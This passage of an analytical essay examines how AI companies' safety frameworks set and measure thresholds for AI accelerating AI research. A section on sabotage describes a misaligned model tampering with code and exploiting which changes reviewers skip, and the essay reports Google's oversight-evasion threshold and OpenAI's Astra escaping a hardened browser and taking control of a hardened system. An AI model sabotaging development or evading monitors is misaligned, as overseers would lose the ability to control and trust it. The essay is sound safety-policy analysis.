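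Summaries of the threshold tend to mention only one of its two baselines, though a company can meet the threshold on either one and miss it on the other. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's phrase "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which compares current progress with past progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, which is a hypothetical current pace that has to be estimated.

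### Progress without AI becomes harder to estimate

Both baselines in Anthropic's threshold refer to progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Every year, fewer people know from experience what such progress would look like. New staff have never worked without agents, and the code and computers have changed since agents came into use. No leading company still develops models without AI, so there is no obvious control group.

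A trial that took AI away from some teams for a month could overstate how much more productive they are than if they had never adopted it, because researchers who have come to rely on agents may work more slowly without them than researchers who never had them. Suppose a team produces 100 units of work with AI and 45 when it loses access, but would have produced 60 if it had never adopted AI and had organised its work without it. The trial would show that the team is 2.2 times as productive with AI, but it is only 1.7 times as productive as it would have been had it never adopted AI. A month is also too short to show how AI's earlier contributions affect later research.

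Using the past rate as the baseline requires deciding when AI's contribution became significant. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude Code partway through that period. If AI had already raised the period's average rate by 10%, the measured factor of 1.9 would become about 2.1 relative to a period with no AI help. If a fifth of the recent increase was unrelated to AI, as METR's guess about the causes suggests, the factor would be about 1.6 relative to the present rate without AI. Both adjustments are defensible, but they use different baselines and put the company on opposite sides of the threshold.

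The choice of baseline period can also raise the threshold. Suppose the rate of progress was 1 in 2024 and rose to 1.4 in 2025, partly because of AI. If the faster rate lasted for three generations of models, and the company decides that AI's help in 2025 was not yet significant, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8.

Comparing each model with the recent trend would be worse still. If progress sped up by 20% every six months, each comparison would show only a modest change, but after two years the pace would have more than doubled. Anthropic's threshold avoids this because it excludes the years when AI contributed significantly. Some of Anthropic's summaries are less clear. The September system card concludes that the new model's ability to accelerate research is "in line with current trends", which is reassuring only if the reader knows how fast the current trend is. OpenAI's fixed reference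 to 2024 can't drift, though OpenAI still has to separate AI's effect from that of the chips and staff it has added since.

### The incentives on both sides

Competition discourages companies from holding back a model. In the two-company example, the company with wider adoption does research 63% faster than its rival, and few safeguards would set it back as much as losing that advantage. OpenAI's new monitoring, for comparison, had a computing overhead of about 20%. In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion while urging an industry-wide pause. In August, Anthropic said it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A leading company seems unlikely to underuse its best model just to avoid extra security work. It would have a stronger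 reason to do so if the trigger called for a halt, as OpenAI's Critical level does.

The cost of safeguards also discourages a company from finding that it has crossed a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly on the grounds that higher thresholds would have required very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. The new version removed the implied promise to pause, and with it some of that incentive. This kind of change can make findings more honest, but only by requiring less of the company when it makes one. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive on closer reading, particularly because the new risk reports and safety roadmap make the company more transparent. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to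 promises that a company won't keep.

Companies still have some incentive to avoid finding that a model is past the threshold, and it is strongest for the company in the lead. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and concludes that a model is past the threshold. A company that trails its competitors would lose much less by reaching the same conclusion. An accurate finding would matter most for the leader, since its models are likely to be the most dangerous.

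These pressures do not cancel out, because a company that uses its model too little falls behind its competitors, while one that measures less or chooses a more demanding baseline loses no research speed. It can adopt a model as fully as possible and still take a long time to conclude that research has doubled in speed. Publicity gives companies some incentive to measure and report AI's help, because impressive figures may attract customers and investors. But the figures that make the best publicity, such as the share of code that Claude writes, are poor measures of the rate of progress, so a company can advertise them without conceding that it has crossed a threshold.

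None of this is evidence that a company has chosen a baseline to avoid safeguards. The available numbers give little reason to suspect the timing of Anthropic's revision, which came sixteen days before Anthropic concluded, on 24 July, that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the revised threshold. On METR's later figures, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times the past rate and about 1.6 times the rate without AI. The second figure is lower, so on those figures Anthropic would have fallen short even without the comparison with the past. Anthropic also published the change and its reason for making it.

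Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on obvious risks that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about releases. But he thinks the bar for relaxing a rule, especially one a company is about to cross, should be much higher. Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company has always been able to revise it. The board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A new baseline can therefore apply before outsiders have had a chance to object.

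## Which risks depend on speed achieved and which on speed available

Waiting for measured acceleration is dangerous only for harms that can come before the measurement. A model that nobody uses cannot speed up research, but someone could still steal it. A model that a company uses for almost everything could tamper with its successor even if research were no faster than before.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop at which AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed automated AI research. It says such automation could increase risk by reducing how much of the research people understand and control, and by leaving less time to respond to new capabilities. Only the loss of time depends on speed, since people can lose control of the research at any pace.

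### When speed itself is the danger

The case for an observed trigger is strongest where the harm is fast progress itself. Testers and lawmakers lose time only when new generations of models arrive sooner. If a shortage of chips keeps a capable model from speeding up research, slowing development would burden the company without giving testers or lawmakers time they lacked. Observed acceleration also reflects every bottleneck, including those nobody predicted, whereas forecasters have to guess at them.

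A company that notices an acceleration late can partly make up for it by pausing. If it takes seven months to recognise that its pace has doubled, it makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 14. A seven-month pause would then put it back on the old schedule, provided nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. Pausing becomes much less realistic at higher speeds. After six months at five times the old pace, the company would have to pause for two years.

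Potential speed still matters as a warning, because a company with an underused model can speed up within weeks by opening it to more staff. One company's pace is also an imperfect measure of how much time society has. If a company that is behind doubles its pace to catch up, the best models in the industry may improve no faster than before. But Toner and colleagues point out that faster research could widen the gap between companies' internal models and those the public can use. Outsiders could then have less time to respond, even while public progress looked steady.

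Google's explanation of its thresholds blurs the difference between potential and realized speed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the thresholds for AI research focus on models that "could accelerate" it to "potentially destabilizing levels". However, the acceleration threshold requires the model to have already been used to speed up progress. The threshold's wording suits the danger of destabilizing speed better than the explanation does, but it suits the danger of theft less well.

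### What stolen weights are worth

The harm from a stolen model depends on what the thief could do with it, whether or not its owner has done the same. Google does not recommend still tighter security at its acceleration threshold, reasoning that a thief who copies the weights does not get the workflows built around them.

The formula for partial adoption gives a rough size for this discount. If a model makes tasks five times faster, an owner who uses it for 70% of research works 2.27 times as fast as without AI. A thief with poorer tools might use it for only 40% and work 1.47 times as fast. The thief's gain in speed would then be a little over a third of the owner's.

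The discount lasts until the thief builds comparable tools. General-purpose agents are easy to obtain, and half of the 349 technical workers in METR's survey from early 2026 regularly used Claude Code. Connecting a model to a research codebase and a computing cluster is harder, but a rival AI company or a state laboratory would already have the codebase and the cluster. Google's argument is therefore most convincing for thieves who do little research of their own, and they would be the least able to exploit the model.

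Tools also keep improving after a theft, and the owner cannot take the weights back. If the thief later uses AI for 70% of its research work, and better tools make that work eight times faster, its research runs 2.58 times as fast as without AI. That is a larger speedup than the owner had achieved at the time of the theft. The relevant potential is therefore what a thief could do with the model for as long as it remains useful.

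At its next level, for models that can fully automate a research team's work, Google warns that anyone with "adequate computational resources" might reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time. It does not rely on the workflow argument there, which makes sense because such a model needs much less of a workflow around it. But models are likely to approach that level gradually, and as they get better at setting up their own tools, a thief loses less by stealing only the weights.

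### What a company can learn from its own progress

Google also argues that it can use its own progress at accelerating research, in addition to tests, to judge whether a model is near the threshold. When it tests whether a model could help with a weapon, it has to allow for attackers who try much harder than its testers did. It sees less need for this with AI research, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into that research than it does itself.

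Toner and colleagues explain that staff at leading AI companies should get more out of these models than most people because they know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and because they develop and test new models partly on their own kind of work. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made by himself. Someone who stole a model would probably not get more out of it than the company's staff in the first few weeks.

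Differences in computing power also support Google's argument, at least for smaller groups that steal a model. If research speed varies with the square root of computing power, a group with a tenth of Google's chips would work at about 32% of Google's pace when neither uses AI. A stolen model that made the group 2.27 times faster would bring it to only 72% of Google's pace without AI. It is less safe to assume such a large gap in computing power if the thief is a state, or a rival that keeps more of its chips for research instead of serving customers.

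Slow progress at Google would show that a model has little potential only if Google were already using the model about as fully as is practical. A company can put as much effort into AI research as any other and still leave much of that research to people. The condition is also hard to meet, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were still rapidly handing more work to AI during 2026 and had probably not finished adopting the models they had.

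Fast progress at a company is therefore much better evidence of what its models can do than slow progress is. If AI has substantially accelerated research at Google, its models can evidently do that, but a lack of acceleration may mean either that the models are too weak or that Google has not yet learned to use them. Google sensibly treats its own progress as a supplement to testing. But it defines the acceleration threshold by what has already happened, so a test that revealed unused potential would not by itself put a model over the threshold.

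### Sabotage without faster research

A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, can do more damage the more access it has and the less people check its work. Suppose such a model tampers with five changes to a company's code, and a careful reviewer would recognise the tampering in each. The company is short of chips, so its research is no faster than before, but the model writes most of the code and people carefully review only a tenth of the changes. If they pick changes at random, the chance that they review at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

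At a second company, research runs 1.5 times as fast, but people review 60% of the changes. The chance of catching the tampering there is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A trigger based on speed would apply to the second company first, although the first company's problem is more urgent. Both companies' detection figures are optimistic, since a capable model might work out which changes reviewers tend to skip.

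Speed and reliance often rise together. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but that code review limited how much of the gain reached finished software. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A company can speed up by reviewing less, but this also makes it easier to sabotage. So a rise in speed is some evidence of growing reliance, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that reliance isn't growing.

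Developers already assess sabotage risk without waiting for research to speed up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Google added a threshold of this kind in April 2026. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. None of these steps depends on speed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the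 threshold arguably the most important of the new early levels, but criticises its definition as vague and objects that Google does not explain which tests would show that a model has reached it. A clearer definition would fix these weaknesses, but measuring speed better would not make a speed trigger a good test for sabotage.

### METR's 2025 trial

Observed triggers also have a practical advantage, because people have been bad at predicting how much AI will speed up real work. The best-known evidence comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then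 a random draw decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Outside experts in economics expected a 39% cut, and those in machine learning expected 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the programmers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

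Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The models were unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

Preliminary work helps explain why capability tests can mislead. Agents running on their own could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the same projects, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count these solutions as successes, but a maintainer would still have to finish them, which can take longer than writing the code from scratch.

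Even at the time, the slowdown did not apply to AI use in general. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated from a trial with 96 Google engineers that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers all did a task set by the researchers, while METR's programmers worked on projects they knew very well.

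### The disappearing comparison group

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 to update its earlier result, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true speed-up. Any company measuring its own acceleration would face the same problem.

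The main reason is that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made things worse. People who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took.

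An experiment can miss a large effect if programmers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40, for an average saving of 34%. If the programmer withholds those 40 tasks, the experiment finds a saving of only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis that deliberately leans towards large effects, estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Selection could therefore explain part of the gap between METR's data and the programmers' enthusiasm, but on these assumptions it does not raise a small speed-up to a doubling of speed.

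The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He found it plausible that AI had slowed him down at the time, but much less plausible that the models released a few months later would.

Methods that need no comparison group have given much higher figures. The median respondent in METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR expects speed to exceed value because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quicker. METR (2026) also used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its own technical staff did AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026. The analyst thought the true productivity gain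 was substantially lower. These methods cover different people and measure different things, but a company could choose among them to justify almost any figure from no effect to a large multiple.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a promising alternative in which everyone gets AI but the model varies. In a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

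This design does not require anyone to work without AI, so METR can repeat it with each new model. But it does not measure AI's total effect, and a gain on one easily scored task may not carry over to the rest of research. It is also better evidence of potential acceleration than of realized acceleration, because participants had the model available for the whole task, whereas a company's researchers may use it for only part of their work.

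### From programmers to AI companies

The 2025 trial does not establish how much AI accelerates research at an AI company. Its programmers used models that are now far out of date and worked on mature code that they knew better than almost anyone. Researchers at AI companies write a lot of new code for experiments, use tools built for that purpose, and often get new models before the public does. These differences suggest a larger gain on individual tasks. But the trial measured time per task, and finishing tasks faster does not necessarily mean faster progress overall.

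The trial's lasting lesson is its warning against inferring acceleration directly from capability tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two have the highest scores on its capabilities index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

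METR now assesses available and achieved speed separately. When evaluating Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing a model helps mainly with the first question, and the second requires evidence from inside the company. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same way and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but referred readers to its longer assessment at Anthropic for a broader view.

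Measured speed should not replace capability tests altogether. Becker and colleagues found that participants worked more slowly with the models, but they allow that better prompting or tools might have produced a speed-up with the same models. A trial of this kind measures what particular people achieve with a model, so, like Google's own progress, it is a limited guide to what a thief might achieve.

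### Safeguards that can wait for measured speed

An observed trigger suits safeguards that give people more time, such as a pause in development or a longer testing period before each release. The harm they address grows with the speed actually reached, and a company that applies them late can still recover some of the lost time. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is the right kind of response to fast progress, but waiting for several months of fivefold speed means there is a lot of lost time to make up.

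Protection against theft should depend on what a capable user could do with a model. This protection also takes so long to build that a company that waits until the speed-up is visible will start too late. Google ties security level 3, a safeguard against theft, to acceleration that has already happened, which is better suited to judging the danger of fast progress. This mismatch does least harm if Google uses its models to nearly their full potential and already has better security than the threshold requires.

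Logging, monitoring of agents and checks on AI-written training data have to be in place by the time a model has enough access and trust to do serious damage. That could be its first day of internal use, before there is any research speedup to measure.

Measured speed could still help a company decide when to relax its protection against theft. If its researchers have used a model as fully as they can for several months and research has hardly sped up, a thief with similar resources probably couldn't use it to speed up research much either. The company could then reasonably spend less on guarding against that use of the weights, but it would still have reason to check the model's work.

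## Triggers that act earlier

A company can tie its trigger to something that comes before a measured doubling of research speed, such as a smaller speed-up, a forecast, or wider use of the model. These options can be compared using the earlier timeline, in which research speed doubles over six months, the company starts training a successor in month 4, and a trigger that waits for a confirmed doubling fires in month 13.

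### A lower warning level

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published for feedback in March of that year. It argues that it could be extremely dangerous for AI to make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress covers better training methods, prompts and tools around the model, but not more or better chips. If a company used to halve the computing power it needed for a given result every twelve months, it would do so every four months at triple speed. Forethought proposes that the company pause at double speed unless it already has strong protections, including security against state-backed thieves, monitoring that keeps a misaligned model from tampering with development, and an outside body that signs off on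 major decisions.

Forethought's warning level is lower than it looks because it counts only software progress. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms have to improve at three times their usual pace before overall progress doubles. Forethought's danger level is therefore about the same as Anthropic's trigger, and its warning level is well below that.

The warning fires when the company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company takes a reading every two months. Forethought chose a long period to make false alarms from lucky runs less likely, which it should do well. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises 14 points a year, with the same 3-point scatter as before. The warning requires a rise of 42 points in 18 months instead of the usual 21, and chance alone would almost never produce the extra 21. A company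 that thinks AI is highly likely to be the cause can use a shorter version, which requires one year's progress in six months. That takes only 7 points more than usual, which chance alone would produce in about one reading in twenty.

The long averaging period also delays the warning. In the timeline, the 18-month version fires in month 24, eleven months after the trigger it should precede, because the average reaches double only once all the slower months have dropped out. The six-month version fires in month 12. This comparison is a little unfair, since Forethought designed the warning for research that continues to accelerate towards triple speed. The table shows how early or late the warning would come if research speed rose evenly from normal to triple and then stayed there, ignoring measurement error and the wait between readings.

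| Time taken to reach triple speed | Three years' progress in 18 months | One year's progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None (a sudden jump) | 9 months late | 3 months late |
| 12 months | 3 months late | 3 months early |
| 18 months | at the same moment | 6 months early |
| 24 months | 3 months early | 9 months early |

If the company's research speed suddenly triples and stays there, the warning triggers after nine months. The company makes 27 months of progress in that time, and the nine months at normal speed before the jump bring the total to three years. It therefore makes more than two years of progress at a speed Forethought considers dangerous before it has to pause.

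The measure also leaves a lot to judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had been 1.9 times as fast as before for about a year. If software and computing power sped up equally, the 18 months to October 2026 contain about 29 months of software progress, too few to trigger the warning. If computing power contributed only at its old pace, software progress must have been about 2.8 times as fast as before, again using Anthropic's illustration. That gives about 40 months, enough to trigger the warning. Both figures use METR's earlier period as the baseline, which is more recent than Forethought's baseline.

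False alarms could come from real progress that AI did not cause. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when its agents were too weak to have caused it. Forethought wants a company in that position to pause at least temporarily while it investigates the cause, so even a false alarm would significantly delay its work.

### A test of autonomous research

Forethought adds a second condition because its speed measure fails if acceleration is sudden. The AI company tests whether each new model can carry out AI research tasks on its own. For example, it might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up research much. The test only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace of progress would almost certainly pass, so it doesn't have to estimate the speed-up.

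A company can run such a test before any researcher uses the model, which avoids both the adoption delay and the detection delay. If the model passes, the company pauses. If the company doubts that the model would speed up research, it can give a few employees access and run a randomised trial and a survey. If it then decides to proceed, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause.

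Models pass easy tests long before they transform research. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum score on one of Anthropic's test suites while progress still looked steady, so a pause then would probably have looked like a false alarm. Forethought expects companies to replace tests as models approach passing them, but a company that writes its own replacements could keep making the tests harder while its research accelerated.

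Having outsiders judge the test would help. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt once an independent body determines that models can complete half of the tasks that take people two months. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) similarly looks for abilities that come before the dangerous one, to put existing thresholds into practice. Like other capability tests, either approach could still miss what slows people down in real work.

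Anthropic used to have an earlier trigger. Under its March 2025 policy, it tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company aimed to be close to meeting its next security standard by the time a model could do them, and it promised to publish an update at that point and start testing for the full research thresholds. The current policy has no such checkpoint, although Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. That seems right, since fairly frequent errors would be acceptable in a first warning that required only better logs and a security plan.

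### Acting on a forecast

The March 2025 policy also allowed Anthropic to act before a speed-up arrived. Its highest research threshold applied if the company "observed or projected" two years of progress in one, measured by the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. More computing power contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and improvements after training 3. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a roughly thousandfold increase.

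Because that wording referred to the best model in the world, Anthropic could not have stayed below the threshold by making little use of its own models. The current "observe or expect" wording lacks this advantage. But the earlier wording did not require AI to be the cause, so a surge in chip spending could have set it off, a false alarm for anyone concerned about AI automating research.

A forecast can remove more delay than any measurement. If the company in the timeline correctly predicted in month 3 that the doubling would come, it would act ten months earlier than if it waited for confirmation, and a month before it started training the successor. But Anthropic does not specify how likely the doubling has to be, or how soon it has to come, before the company "expects" it. If staff put the chance of a doubling at 40% within six months and 80% within two years, the company could honestly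 report that it expects a doubling or that it does not, depending on the period it has in mind.

Some kinds of evidence should be enough to require a company to expect an acceleration in AI research. The first is the company's own plans. If it intends to double its use of a model, the formula for partial adoption gives a rough forecast of how much faster research work will go. Progress may speed up by less, but the company should then have to explain what would limit the gain.

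A rising series of estimates is another early trigger. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5x to about 1.9x during the autumn, partly because the later figures included different models. Even so, they give little reason to expect the speed-up to stop just short of 2x. Whether AI's own contribution will reach a doubling is less certain, because that depends on how much of the acceleration has other causes.

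A stricter rule could require the company to record a probability and a date in every risk report, and to add safeguards if, say, the chance of a doubling within nine months reached 30%. Outsiders could later check how accurate the forecasts were. The 2025 policy did require forecasts, but only informal ones about how test results might improve before the next round of testing, and Anthropic described the forecasting methods as open research questions.

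Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, seven in ten alarms under this rule would be false if the company acted whenever the chance was exactly 30%. That might be acceptable if an alarm led only to better logging, but it would be very disruptive if an alarm led to a halt. Real forecasts are less well calibrated, and they err in both directions. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down, while Ryan Greenblatt expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR found at Anthropic.

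### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets an alert threshold below each of its critical levels. The alert should come early enough that a model can't reach the critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment. Suppose a model would be critical at a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and assessments are six months apart. The alert should then be at 50. If scores start rising by 10 points a month, Google would have to lower the alert to 20 or run its tests every three months. Its framework provides for both adjustments.

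This works less well for Google's acceleration level, which depends on what researchers have already done with a model. Google could test the model thoroughly and still not know how close the researchers were to that level. It could set the alert at a smaller measured speed-up, but smaller changes take longer to detect. Under the assumptions that gave seven months to detect a doubling, a 20% increase would take about 20 months to detect.

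The alert could still work if Google based it on planned use. Google allows alerts to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results, so before giving more staff access to a model, it could ask whether the planned use would meet the acceleration level before the next assessment. This alert would be a forecast, but staff would find it harder to put off because a specific decision would prompt it. The framework does not commit Google to asking the question.

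It also gives Google considerable freedom after an alert. The company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. If it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Adjusting a badly placed alert is reasonable, but a company that moved it after every alarm would lose the safety margin, and outsiders might not find out. Most false alarms, at least, would require only an extra assessment.

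Google conducts its full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It checks other versions during development "as appropriate", but a model that Google keeps for internal research has no release that would require the full assessment.

### Triggers based on use

Rather than forecast how much a model will be used, a company can measure how much it is used already. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They present these as evidence for companies and governments rather than as triggers, but several should move before the pace of progress does:

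- Permission lists record which actions AI systems may take, and how much human approval each one needs. A company has to change the permissions before an agent can start a large training run by itself, so this metric can move before the automation even begins.
- The distribution of computing power shows how much of it goes to running models inside the company. This rises as soon as staff give agents more work.
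- Software that tracks researchers' time could show them moving from writing code to directing agents and checking their output.
- Surveys can record how much AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to scale up a training run. The company could attach the questions to its existing approval forms.

Other metrics on the list change too late to serve as early triggers. The computing power needed for a given result falls after research succeeds, and the number of researchers would probably fall later still. The share of research spending that goes to computing is easy to calculate, but a company can raise it by buying chips for a larger training run without automating anything.

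Suppose the company in the timeline has to add safeguards once its model handles a quarter of research time. If the model makes tasks five times faster, research speed at that point is 1.25 times the baseline. The company reaches that speed halfway through month 2, more than two months before it starts training the successor. Anthropic's record suggests that this kind of trigger could also act earlier in practice. A trigger set at Claude leading 10% of research and development work would have fired by August 2026, before METR finished assessing the speed-up in October.

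Heavy use of AI does not necessarily produce results, so a usage trigger would raise false alarms about the pace of progress. Many of these alarms would still be justified as warnings of possible sabotage. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because more AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if the company is also finding more defects in AI-written work.

The remaining discretion is mostly in how terms are defined and how honestly people report. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might protect their reputations by understating AI's part in their decisions, and that time-tracking software raises privacy concerns. A company could also formally require human approval while staff approve everything without reading it.

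Anthropic already has one rule based on use, which requires its risk reports to cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model deployed just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a report for about seven months. But Anthropic also has a 30-day deadline for analysing internal models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already reported, and it says these include, at a minimum, models used for such research. If it applies this consistently, it should publish an analysis within weeks of recognising that a model is being used this way.

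However, Anthropic does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". A model that ran hundreds of experiments with a person approving each batch might not count, though it could do nearly as much harm.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) has the same difficulty with a stricter rule. It starts from a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper proposes four minimum safeguards but acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Permission lists could make such a rule easier to check, especially if the company also recorded how long people spent on each approval and how often they refused.

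### Making the company prove that it is below the threshold

All of these remedies need some positive sign before they take effect. A company could instead treat the trigger as met unless it can show otherwise, as Anthropic did in its March 2025 policy. Anthropic had to show that each model it fully assessed was sufficiently far below the thresholds, or else "act as though the model has surpassed" them. It anticipated that there might be a substantial period when no model was demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk.

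In the timeline, this rule would apply in month 0, which would remove all thirteen months of delay. But the safeguards would be difficult to lift. With the same monthly readings and 3-point scatter, a company whose research had not sped up would need about seven months to rule out a doubling, as long as it takes to detect a real one. By then it would probably have another model to clear. If companies could use only speed data to clear their models, the safeguards would be more or less permanent.

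While models are weak, capability tests are a quicker way to show that safeguards aren't needed. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once models can do them, the company needs a more complicated argument to avoid the safeguards, and it decides for itself whether that argument is good enough. In February 2026, while this requirement still applied, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 despite its own growing doubts. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy that drops the requirement but still has the weakness that the company judges its own arguments.

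A shared rule might be easier to keep than one a company adopts alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to make developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability limits. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, which is the main reason a company might abandon a strict burden of proof. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

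### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI acted before it was certain about Astra's cyber capabilities. When it restricted work on the model on 7 August 2026, it had a few days of new test results and could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

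Later tests confirmed the alarm. By 1 September, OpenAI had given Astra a new set of 20 recent, serious software flaws, in case the model had seen the older ones in training. Astra found and used two further, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI therefore took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion.

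A rule about what a company cannot rule out still depends on when the company starts to have doubts, and some critics thought OpenAI should have reached this point sooner. It had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued in July that if the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify the model responsible as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

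The same approach would be harder to apply to research speed. OpenAI could settle its doubts about Astra by giving the model more tests, whereas a company that suspected its research had doubled in speed might wait seven months for an answer. If the temporary safeguards slow research by 10%, the company loses two and a half days of work over 25 days and about three weeks over seven months. With a full pause for seven months, the company would lose far more work and couldn't measure how fast its research was going.

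Temporary measures against a suspected speed-up should therefore allow research to continue. Examples include logging, monitoring and tighter access to the weights. Such measures can still slow research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, although it also paused training.

### Safeguards before wide internal use

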